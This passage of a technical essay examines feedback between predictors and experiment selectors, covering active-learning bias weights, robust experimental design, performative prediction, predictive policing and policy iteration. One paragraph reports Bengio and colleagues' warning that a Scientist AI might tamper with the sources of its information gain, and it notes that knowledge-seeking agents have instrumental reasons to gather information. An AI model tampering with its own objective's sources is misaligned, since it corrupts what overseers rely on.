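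The method depends on the recorded probabilities. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that when a selector draws at random with known probabilities, the bias in its sample is also known exactly. Estimating the weights afterwards is less reliable. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026), weights estimated by logistic regression corrected the measured accuracy well when the selector had spread its choices widely, but not at all when it had used uncertainty sampling.

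A selector that always runs the top-ranked experiment gives every other experiment zero probability, so weighting cannot correct the sampling bias in its records. The usual fix is to add randomness. The selector can choose uniformly at random in a small share of trials, or sample experiments with probabilities that increase with their scores.

### When correcting the bias fails to help

Most active learners choose from a fixed pool and label each item only once. The pool shrinks with every choice, and simple inverse weights are then no longer unbiased. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived two weighted estimates of the loss that are. The first, R_PURE, gives the mth of M items chosen from a pool of N the weight

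1/(N·q) + (M − m)/N

where q is the probability with which the selector chose that item. This estimate overweights early choices. If the selector picks 10 items out of 100 purely at random, the first gets a weight of 1.09 and the last 0.91. The second estimate, R_LURE, removes the imbalance with the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1)

The weight is always 1 under random choice. If the selector was five times as likely as random choice to pick the first item, that item's weight is 0.27. If it was one-fifth as likely, the weight is 4.6. Both estimates require every item left in the pool to have some chance of selection. Otherwise, they leave out the excluded items' share of the loss.

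Farquhar and colleagues first tested the weights by fitting a straight line to curved data. The selector favoured unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line away from the best one. With the weights, a few labelled points gave nearly the same line as labelling the whole pool would have.

They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, and R_LURE also made that estimate less noisy. Yet the networks trained with the weights had slightly higher loss on test images, and the harm to their accuracy was a little larger. They repeated the comparison with images of clothing, another kind of network and a balanced set of digits. Each time, the weights made little difference or slightly hurt performance.

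They explain this as two errors offsetting each other. Active learning picks hard examples, so the training loss overstates the loss on typical ones. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, because the network has adapted to those particular examples. For the straight line, the overfitting error was small, so removing the selection error helped. For the network on digits, the two errors were similar in size and roughly cancelled.

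These measurements show that the errors offset each other in the estimated loss, but not that the offsetting made the unweighted networks better. The earlier argument about tables suggests another reason: if a predictor is very flexible, there is little for reweighting the records to correct, and it may mostly add noise. Ge and colleagues' result for well-specified models is consistent with this explanation.

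David MacKay noted the bias in 1992 but dismissed it, citing the cancellation described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this defence assumes a well-specified model. Many practitioners ignore the issue. Farquhar and colleagues found that only two of 15 highly cited papers on active learning with images mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (2026) still describes the problem as "ill-addressed" in its field.

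The weights are more clearly useful for testing a finished predictor, because the test examples play no part in training. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), estimates of a model's error had near-zero bias when they used the R_LURE weights, while a version without them was biased.

### Choosing experiments with a wrong model

In Bayesian experimental design, the selector picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain, and the predictor updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Both steps use the model, so a wrong model can harm both the choice of data and the conclusions.

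Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, call the usual measure of information gain "self-referential" because it assumes that the model generates the data. This assumption alone can make an experiment look very informative. They simulated a test of two product variants on 100 subjects, in which the counts varied more than the model allowed. The standard design had a typical error of 0.106, compared with 0.109 for a random split of the subjects, so optimising the design gained almost nothing. The model was also overconfident, with stated ranges that contained the true values much less often than they should have.

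A design can still work well when its model is wrong. When the same team fitted a straight line to data with more extreme noise than the model assumed, the standard design cut the typical error from 0.68 to 0.26, and their robust method improved on it only slightly.

The robust method is designed for the worst case among all processes within a set distance of the model. In practice, it gives the data less influence by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1. In the two-variant test, an α of 0.115 reduced the error to 0.090 with random splits and to 0.071 with the best design. But for α at or below about 0.15, the best design assigned all 100 subjects to one variant, so the forecast for the other came entirely from the prior. This was safe in the simulation because the true rates were drawn from that same prior, but a real experimenter could not assume that.

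*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) studies a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. When the model was right, the standard selector measured close to both objects and found them. When some readings were corrupted, it explored poorly and failed to find both. The paper's alternative replaces the likelihood with a loss that gives suspicious readings less weight, and it found both objects. This changes how the predictor learns as well as what data it receives, so the predictor is no longer trained only on likelihood.

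In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) changed only the selection rule. They split a predictor's squared error into three parts: the error of the best predictor in the class, the squared gap between that predictor and the fitted one, and an interaction between the two. The selector cannot change the first part. In the temperature example, the line y = 3x has a total squared error of 184. The first part accounts for 14 of this, and the other 170 comes from the choice to measure only at temperatures 0 and 1.

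The interaction is zero for ordinary straight-line fits, but in other models the two errors can reinforce or offset each other. Tang and colleagues built a selector that chooses informative experiments, keeps the sample similar to the cases the predictor will be used on, and favours experiments where the two errors should offset each other. They tested it on fitting a line to a curve, searching for signal sources, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. When the model was misspecified, the selector had the lowest error in all three tests.

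The reasons for this success are less clear. In the search and blood-sample tests, the best selector's sample was the least similar to the cases to be predicted, so similarity cannot explain the result. In the straight-line test, the interaction should have been zero, so the improvement probably came from a smaller gap between the fitted line and the best one.

### Is an information-seeking selector neutral?

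A selector that maximises information gain does not optimise for yield, but the designer's choice of what the information is about can still bring a goal into the data, as noted earlier. That choice can also leave a gap in coverage. Suppose the stated target gives catalyst A no weight and the predictor is a table, so trials of A carry no information about the other catalysts. The selector then never runs trials of A.

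The predictor's own model also affects which experiment is chosen. After ten measurements at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 4, the straight-line predictor's assumptions imply the least uncertainty at the middle of the line. A test at temperature 2 therefore gets the lowest score for informativeness, about half that of another test at either end. Yet it would be the most useful test, because the forecast at 2 is off by 4 and the forecasts at the ends are already correct.

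A larger set of models reduces this problem but does not remove it. The psychology system in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* compares several candidate theories. If all the candidates make the same confident forecast for a stimulus, that stimulus scores zero, even if they are all wrong. The selector therefore does not favor stimuli that would expose the shared mistake until the agents that propose theories produce one with a different forecast.

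Researchers can check a selector against information from outside its model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a language model that states its beliefs about a scientific question and picks the experiment with the highest expected gain under those beliefs. The study measured both how much the model's uncertainty fell and how much probability it gave to the correct conclusion. The second measure would expose a selector that made its model more confident without making it more accurate.

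The main defence of information-seeking selectors is that they choose experiments to gain information, with no preference for successful outcomes. The formula for information gain supports this, since swapping the labels "success" and "failure" throughout would leave the information gain of every experiment unchanged but reverse the choices of a yield-seeking selector. An information-seeking selector can still leave a predictor inaccurate.

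This reply is sound for a selector that picks from a fixed list of harmless experiments. It is weaker for a program that can act more freely, because such a program can pursue knowledge for its own sake. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes theoretical "knowledge-seeking agents" whose utility function is information gain. A record of informative choices also doesn't prove that a selector has no other aim. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains, free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility, so agents with very different goals would all have reason to collect it.

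In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a Scientist AI that draws experiments at random, favoring those expected to yield more information about competing theories. They warn that such a system might tamper with the sources of that information gain, and they suggest excluding tampering from the experiments it may consider. They also want a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, which ranking by information alone would not do. Because the system draws at random, operators could in principle record the probabilities and use them to weight the results. But the results would still include no data from experiments that the guardrail blocks.

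## Where repeated retraining settles

Each refit of the predictor changes the selector's next choices, which then change the next refit. This loop may settle on a predictor that further retraining leaves unchanged, or it may never settle.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the data it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank forecasts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The predictor in an experiment loop is usually performative in a milder way, because its forecasts influence which experiments produce the next data.

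### Stable and optimal predictors

The theory describes the feedback with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a predictor with weights θ. Perdomo and colleagues study a rule they call repeated risk minimisation:

θₜ₊₁ = the weights with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same predictor. It is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it brings about.

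Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. In a simplified version, if the forecast for heads is q, the true chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2q. If the first forecast is 0.5, retraining gives forecasts of 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, which approach 0.75. A forecast of 0.75 is stable because it makes the true chance 0.75 as well. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 0.83, which makes the true chance 0.77. This forecast is slightly too high, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

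Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two ways of reducing the loss: learning, which fits the current data better, and steering, which moves the data to where prediction is easier. A refit in the retraining loop can reduce the loss only through learning, because it holds the records fixed.

An operator can test whether a predictor is stable by retraining it on the data it brings about and checking whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing for optimality is harder because it requires knowing how every other predictor would do on the data that predictor would bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable predictor to an echo chamber, since the data it brings about give no reason to change it even if a better predictor exists.

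### When retraining converges

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move, on average, when the weights change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point. The third number, β, measures how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable predictor if

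ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example this factor is 0.2, so the forecast's distance from 0.75 shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

Curvature matters because it limits how far the best fit moves when the data shift. Suppose the loss is y·θ, which has no curvature in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data respond with y = εθ, where ε > 0. If θ is positive, y is positive too, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Retraining moves θ there, which makes y negative, so the loss is now lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore jumps between the two ends forever, however small ε is.

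Beyond the threshold, a better algorithm may not help. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that when ρ = εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable predictor can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the weights, although an efficient method exists if ρ is only slightly above 1 relative to the precision required. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular laboratory's loop could still be easy to stabilise.

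Repeated retraining may converge to a predictor that is far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal predictors lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L measures how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound guarantees that they are close when the data barely react to the predictor, but L can be so large that the bound is useless.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the stable predictor is the worst one available. In a simple numerical version, the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the data respond with z = 0.8θ. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, so it converges to the stable predictor, θ = 0. But the loss on the predictor's own data is −0.3θ², which is highest at zero. Starting from θ = 10, each round of retraining raises this loss, from −30 to −19.2 and then to −12.3.

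This example is only weak evidence about a predictor trained on likelihood, because the example's loss is a squared error with the term z²/2 left out. If that term is restored, the loss on the predictor's own data is 0.02θ², and the stable predictor is also the best.

Genuine forecasts can have the same problem. The 2025 paper *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a predictor can pass very demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it brings about and still have the highest possible performative loss. A simple case is an event that happens with exactly the forecast probability. Every forecast is then stable, but a forecast of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69, the highest of all, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of 0.

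### A selector that jumps

In an experiment loop, the selector is part of the distribution map because it turns the forecasts into the next experiments. If the selector only chooses inputs, the mix of experiments changes but the chance of each outcome in a given experiment does not. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) calls this a covariate shift, as opposed to a concept shift, in which the relation between input and outcome changes.

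A selector that always runs the top-ranked experiment makes the map discontinuous. If the forecast for catalyst A rises from just below B's to just above it, all the trials move from B to A. No finite sensitivity ε bounds such a change, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true despite its influence if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome jumps instead. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. A forecast of 0 brings about a 1, so the retrained predictor forecasts 1, which brings about a 0. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

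Such jumps occur in practice wherever someone acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools. Schools often give extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff.

Input selection alone can cause the same alternation if the predictor is misspecified. In the temperature example, the yields at temperatures 0 to 4 follow a curve, but the predictor can only fit a straight line. Suppose the selector tests the two temperatures with the highest forecasts, and the operators retrain only on the latest round. After tests at 0 and 1, the predictor fits y = 3x, so its highest forecasts are at 3 and 4. After tests there, it fits y = 12 − 3x, so its highest forecasts are back at 0 and 1. The loop alternates forever,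 even though the forecasts don't affect the yields.

A selector that reacts less sharply can end the alternation. Suppose it tests both pairs of temperatures every round and gives the hot pair a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−ks)) of the trials, where s is the slope of the fitted line. With k = 1, the slope goes from 3 to −1.03, then 0.18, then −0.03, and the line settles at y = 1.5. With k = 4, the selector reacts more sharply, and the slope keeps swinging between about 3 and −3.

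Keeping the old records also helps the line settle. Once the selector has tested both pairs, the fit to all four results is the flat line y = 1.5. If the selector breaks ties in favour of the coldest settings, it tests the cold pair again, which tilts the line by 0.11 per degree. Retesting the hot pair makes the line flat again, and the next test of the cold pair tilts it by only 0.06. The line settles, but the selector never tests temperature 2, where the yield is 4.

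Farina and Perdomo proved a general result for training on accumulated data. Regret is the total loss of the predictors used over T rounds, minus the total loss of the single predictor that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T. The operator can draw one of the T predictors at random for each use. No single predictor would have an expected loss more than regret/T below that of this mixture, on the data that results from using the mixture.

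The theorem holds for any distribution map, including one that jumps. Standard regret bounds hold even when an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the current predictor, so they also hold for a selector. If the loss is strongly curved, refitting to the whole record is a no-regret algorithm, and the error shrinks roughly as (log T)/T. For losses that are convex but less curved, the error under gradient descent shrinks as 1/√T.

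In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, refitting to all past results gives forecasts of 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2. A forecast of 1/2 is still wrong by 1/2 every time, because each result is 0 or 1. But the results average 1/2, so no fixed forecast would have done better.

This result fits laboratory loops better than the original theorem does, since laboratories usually keep their old records. But its guarantee covers a random mixture of predictors rather than the latest one, and its bounds for refitting and gradient descent require a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

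### Outcomes that partly follow the forecast

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome itself. A chemist who takes more care over reactions with high forecasts will get higher yields from them. Hardt uses the example of a video platform that displays videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer. He assumes that when the operators use predictor fₜ, the average outcome for input x is

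a · s(x) + b · fₜ(x)

where s(x) is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the predictor, such as the quality of the video, a is the strength of that signal, and b is the strength of the predictor's own influence.

The operators retrain on squared error plus a penalty of d · f(x)², using a predictor that can set each forecast separately. For an input whose average outcome is m, the best forecast v minimises (v − m)² + d · v². The slope of this expression is 2(v − m) + 2dv, which is zero at v = m/(1 + d). Replacing m with the average outcome gives Hardt's recursion:

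fₜ₊₁(x) = (a · s(x) + b · fₜ(x)) / (1 + d)

A forecast that this rule leaves unchanged must equal a · s(x) / (1 + d − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that value by b/(1 + d), so retraining converges from every starting point if and only if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. The table shows the forecasts for an input with s(x) = 1, starting from a forecast of zero.

| a | b | d | Forecasts after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Limit |
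|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 3, 7 | none |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 | 1/3 |

The first row shows pure input selection. With b = 0 and full coverage, the forecast is right after one round and stays right, by the pointwise argument given earlier. In the second row, the forecast of 2 is also right, because the predictor's influence has raised the average outcome from 1 to 2. A platform that used this forecast to measure quality would overestimate quality by a factor of two.

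In the last row, the penalty curves the loss enough for retraining to settle despite the strong influence, but it makes the forecast less accurate. The forecast settles at 1/3, while the average outcome is 5/3, five times as much. The only forecast that would match the average outcome it leads to is −1, and retraining without the penalty moves away from it.

Hardt points out that the penalised forecasts still rank the inputs correctly. If one video has twice the quality of another, its forecast also ends up twice as high, so a selector that uses only the ranking loses nothing. This requires b to be the same for every input. Suppose the signals of two experiments are 1 and 1.2, but a forecast influences only the first experiment, with b = 0.5. Without a penalty, their forecasts tend to 2 and 1.2, which reverses the ranking. This could happen if a laboratory takes special care over some kinds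 of experiment.

Operators can measure the influence from three successive forecasts. In the last row, the forecast rises by 0.08 and then by 0.032, a ratio of 0.4. Multiplying that ratio by 1 + d gives b = 2. This works only if the signal and the influence stay constant over those rounds.

The recursion also applies to likelihood training on successes and failures if the forecasts and true probabilities are in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). With a signal of 1 and no influence or penalty, the forecast is a 73% chance of success. With b = 0.5, the log-odds approach 2, which is an 88% chance.

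### Predictive policing

Some police departments use software to forecast where crime will occur and send more officers there. The incidents those officers find become training data for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for one of two areas, and its share of the balls is the current estimate of that area's share of crime. Every day, someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

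When both areas have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of each colour is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

When the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate gets all the patrols in the long run, with probability 1. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second. With equal patrols, 11 of every 21 new balls belong to the second area. It therefore gets slightly more patrols, and then an even larger share of the new balls. A split in proportion to crime would send the second area only 52% of the patrols.

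The urn goes wrong because the police record incidents but not visits that found nothing, so a higher count in one area could reflect either more crime or more patrols. A predictor trained on the location and outcome of every visit would learn the rates of 10% and 11%, as long as officers kept visiting both areas.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. In one simulation, patrols were split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, and the top area should have received 56.7% of them. In the other, the top area was paired with a randomly chosen area and should have received 61.0%. In both simulations its share went to 100%. Reports from residents reduce the error, since they don't depend on where officers go. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officers' own findings, the urn formula gives the top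 area about 60% of patrols in the first pairing and 66% in the second.

The correction is to discard records in proportion to how often officers visit the area. Suppose two areas have equal crime rates, but 90% of patrols go to the first and 10% to the second. Officers might find 45 incidents in the first area and 5 in the second. Dropping 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves 4.5 from each on average. This has the same purpose as importance weighting and also fails for an area that officers never visit. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn approached the right shares.

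The team also simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, for a year at a time. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct values. When the team applied the correction to its input data, the shares stayed noisy but fluctuated around the correct values. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports a similar drift in simulations of Baltimore, where patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

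These studies demonstrate the mechanism in models fed with real crime data, not in a police department. The Oakland work built on a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The Markup (2021) pointed out that they ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime data and did not use predictions that police had acted on. PredPol's founders later reported that in Los Angeles, arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That comparison doesn't rule out feedback, because human analysts also rely on records of where officers went. Field evidence is scarce across this subject, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of predictors in the real world.

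### Stability and the selection objective

Because the loss is prediction error, a stable predictor is as accurate as its model class allows on the data it brings about, but the selector may not have maximised its objective.

Suppose catalyst A's three successes in ten trials were bad luck, and A really works 60% of the time, while B works 55% of the time. A selector that optimizes for successes runs only B from then on. The forecast for B approaches 0.55, no new result contradicts the forecast of 0.3 for A, and retraining stops changing the predictor. A selector that optimizes for failures starts with A, which has the lower forecast. As results come in, A's forecast rises above B's, and this selector also switches to B. Both loops end with a stable predictor and nearly all trials going to B. Because B fails more often than A, it is the best choice for the selector that optimizes for failures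 and the worst for the one that optimizes for successes.

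## When the loop works as policy iteration

The loop may settle on the best experiments or get stuck on poor ones. Whether its choices improve depends on how well refitting the predictor serves as policy evaluation and ranking the experiments serves as policy improvement.

### Exact policy iteration

Suppose a chemist decides each day how to use a reactor whose catalyst bed is either fresh or worn. With a fresh bed, the chemist can run the reactor hot, which yields 1 but wears out the bed, or cool, which yields 0.6 and keeps the bed fresh. With a worn bed, the chemist can run the reactor for a yield of 0.2 or spend the day regenerating the bed, which yields nothing but makes it fresh again. The chemist discounts future yields by a factor of γ = 0.9 per day.

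Write s for the state, here the condition of the bed, and π for the chemist's policy. The policy's value V_π(s) is the expected discounted total of all future rewards for someone who starts in s and follows π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the total for taking action a once and following π afterwards:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of V_π over the possible next states)

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. Policy iteration alternates between two steps. The evaluation step computes Q_π for every state and action. The improvement step replaces π with a new policy π′ that takes the action with the highest Q_π in each state.

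Suppose the chemist starts with a policy of running hot when the bed is fresh and running on when it is worn. Under this policy, the value is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 for a worn bed and 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for a fresh one. Running a fresh bed cool for one day and then returning to this policy has a value of 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.12, which is higher than 2.8. Regenerating a worn bed has a value of 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, which is higher than 2. The improved policy is therefore to run a fresh bed cool and regenerate a worn one, with values of 6 and 5.4 respectively. A second evaluation shows that no other action is better in either state, so this policy is the best one.

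An exact improvement step never makes the policy worse. Following π′ for one day and π afterwards is at least as good as following π throughout, because π′ takes the action with the highest Q_π. By the same reasoning, following π′ for two days before switching to π is at least as good as switching after one day, and so on without end.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves a formula for the size of the gain. It defines the advantage of an action as Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), the benefit of taking it once. The gain from switching to π′ is the average advantage of its actions, divided by 1 − γ. Running cool has an advantage of 3.12 − 2.8 = 0.32, so the gain is 0.32/0.1 = 3.2, which matches the rise from 2.8 to 6. The average is over the states that the new policy visits, but the available data come from the old policy. This mismatch recurs in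 every round of a loop that learns from its own experiments.

### Approximate and conservative steps

An improvement step can make a policy worse if the values are only estimates. Suppose the chemist already has the best policy but overestimates the value of a worn bed by 0.16, putting it at 5.56 instead of 5.4. Running hot then appears to be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.56 = 6.004, slightly more than the 6 from running cool. The chemist switches to alternating between running hot and regenerating, which is actually worth 5.26, or 0.74 less than running cool.

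If no estimated value is off by more than ε, a greedy improvement step can lower the value of a state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this is 18ε. Errors can also build up over many rounds. The classic bound on the long-run gap to the best policy is 2γε/(1 − γ)², or 180ε for the same discount factor (quoted in Scherrer, 2013, *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*).

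Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, switches only part of the way:

π_new = (1 − α) · π + α · π′

The agent follows π′ in a fraction α of its choices and π in the rest. If α is small enough, this mixture improves on π whenever the advantage of π′, averaged over the states that π visits, is positive. The agent can estimate that average before it switches, and π′ need not choose well in every state. If values run from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, an average advantage of 0.1 calls for α = 0.0025 and guarantees a gain of only 0.00125. If the improvement step is accurate to within 0.1, the algorithm may need up to 7,200 rounds before it stops.

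Scherrer notes that a fixed α such as 0.1 works well in practice. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the step size shrinks roughly as 1/k, where k is the round, the number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

States that the current policy rarely reaches remain a problem even with small steps. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, a chain of 50 states leads to a goal, and two of the three available actions lead away from it. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Their algorithm therefore requires a restart distribution, which lets the agent begin in a broad range of states. The guarantee for the final policy weakens in proportion to the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the agent starts there.

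### How closely the loop matches

| Policy iteration | Experiment loop |
|---|---|
| Current policy | The experiments that the selector picks on the current forecasts |
| Evaluation: compute the value of each action | Refit the predictor by likelihood and forecast the outcome of each experiment |
| Improvement: switch to the actions with the highest values | Score the forecasts by the selection objective and pick the top-ranked experiments |
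| Repeat | Run the experiments, add the results to the record and refit |

The loop matches policy iteration most simply when experiments don't affect each other, as with the two catalysts. A catalyst's expected yield is then its action value, whatever the chemist does next. With exact forecasts, a single ranking would find the best catalyst, so the loop needs more rounds only because its forecasts start out wrong. Errors also don't compound. If every forecast of expected yield is within 0.01 of the truth, the top-ranked experiment's expected yield is within 0.02 of the best.

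When one experiment changes the conditions for the next, as in the reactor, the predictor must forecast the next state as well as today's yield. The selector must also add up the rewards over a sequence of steps, which makes it a planner.

A planner usually searches from scratch for the best policy in the new model, rather than taking one improvement step from the current policy. This amounts to running policy iteration to the end inside the model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls this certainty equivalence. The agent keeps refitting its model and at each step computes the optimal policy as if the model were true. According to the survey, this makes good use of the data but ignores exploration.

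The loop also lacks the safeguards that guarantee improvement in every round. Exact evaluation covers every state and action, but the predictor has seen only some of them. Conservative policy iteration estimates the advantage of a new policy, then moves the current policy only slightly toward it, whereas the selector may switch all its trials to one experiment because of a single misleading result. At most, such a loop can have a theoretical guarantee about its policies over many rounds.

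### Ross and Bagnell's theorem

Control engineers have long fitted a model to data, designed a controller with it, tested the controller and collected more data where it did badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee that holds even if the model class is misspecified. Each round has three steps:

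1. Collect data. Half come from an exploration distribution ν, a fixed way of choosing states and actions. The other half come from running the current policy.
2. Fit the model to all the data so far, for example by likelihood.
3. Give the model to a planner, which computes the next policy.

The planner is given the cost of each state and action and chooses actions to keep the total cost low. The model is trained only to predict which state follows which, so its loss does not include the goal.

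Their Theorem 4.1 states that after N rounds,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π̄) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c · H · (ε_mdl + ε_rgt)

The terms are as follows:

- J is the expected total discounted cost of a policy in the real system. π̂ is the best of the N policies, π̄ is a mixture that draws one of them at random for each run, and π′ is any policy that someone wants to compare them with.
- ε_oc is the planner's shortfall. It measures how much better π′ would do than the planner's policies inside the learned models, averaged over the rounds.
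- c is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π′ visits them and how often the exploration distribution does.
- H = γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost of one step. It converts errors about the next state into errors about the total cost.
- ε_mdl is the error of the best model in the class, averaged over all the data from all the rounds. The error at one state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. It is zero for a well-specified class.
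- ε_rgt is the average regret of the fitting method, which tends to zero for a no-regret method.

Likelihood training minimises log loss rather than this sum of differences, but if a model's expected log loss exceeds a perfect forecaster's by k, the sum is at most √(2k).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the highest possible total cost is 10. If the planner is perfect and the regret has vanished, a model error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.9 when c is 1 and up to 9 when c is 10. The requirement is even stricter in terms of log loss. An excess log loss of 0.01 corresponds to a model error of up to 0.14. A predictor incurs about that much excess log loss by forecasting 0.50 for an event with a true chance of 0.57. Even when c is 1, the bound is then 12.7, which is above the highest possible total cost and so guarantees nothing. These are worst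 cases, and a real loop may do much better.

Ross and Bagnell compare this result with one-off data collection, in which the operators draw all the data from ν, fit the model once and plan once. The bound becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½(ĉ + c) · H · ε_prd

where ε_prd is the fitted model's error on the data from ν, and ĉ is the largest ratio for the learned policy π̂ itself. Nobody can know ĉ in advance, and it may be huge. If the model underestimates the cost of some rarely explored region, the planner sends the policy there. For example, if the learned policy spends half its time in a region that gets 1% of the exploration data, ĉ is at least 50. With c = 2, the factor in front of H is then at least 26, compared with 2 in the iterative bound.

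The even split of the data between the learned policy and exploration explains why ĉ disappears. A policy's loss depends equally on the model's error where the learned policy goes and its error where π′ goes. Data from the learned policy measure the first error directly, and the second is at most c times the error on the exploration data. So a model that fits both halves of the data well must be accurate in both places.

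The theorem guarantees that either the loop finds a good policy or no model in the class fits the combined data well, in which case the operators need a better class. One-off collection has no such guarantee, because a model can fit its training data well and still lead to a bad policy. The guarantee covers the best policy and the mixture, but it covers the last policy only if the distribution of states that the policies visit converges over the rounds.

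### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls, averaging the results over 20 random seeds. One task was to hover despite noise, with or without a delay in the controls. The algorithm fitted a linear model, which could not fully represent the delay. It recorded 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it.

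The experiments used three exploration distributions: noisy copies of the target trajectory, flights by an expert controller, and expert flights with extra noise in the controls. The iterative method outperformed one-off collection with all three. In each version of the hovering task, one-off collection reached a good policy with only one of the three distributions. The iterative method eventually outperformed the expert too, because it fitted its linear model to the states its own policy visited.

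The rival method, published by Abbeel and Ng in 2005, also refits its model in every round but adds the expert's flights only in the first. It improved at first and then plateaued, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of new exploration data after the first round. When exploration data are a small part of the record, a misspecified model can reach a lower total loss by fitting them worse and the policy's own data better. The same pattern appeared in a harder manoeuvre, in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis with its nose pointing at the centre.

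These results support the theorem under favourable conditions. The experiments ran in a simulator with a known cost function, and the team already had a target trajectory or an expert to imitate. A laboratory looking for an unknown enzyme has no such guide to the states that good policies visit.

### Robots that learn from video predictions

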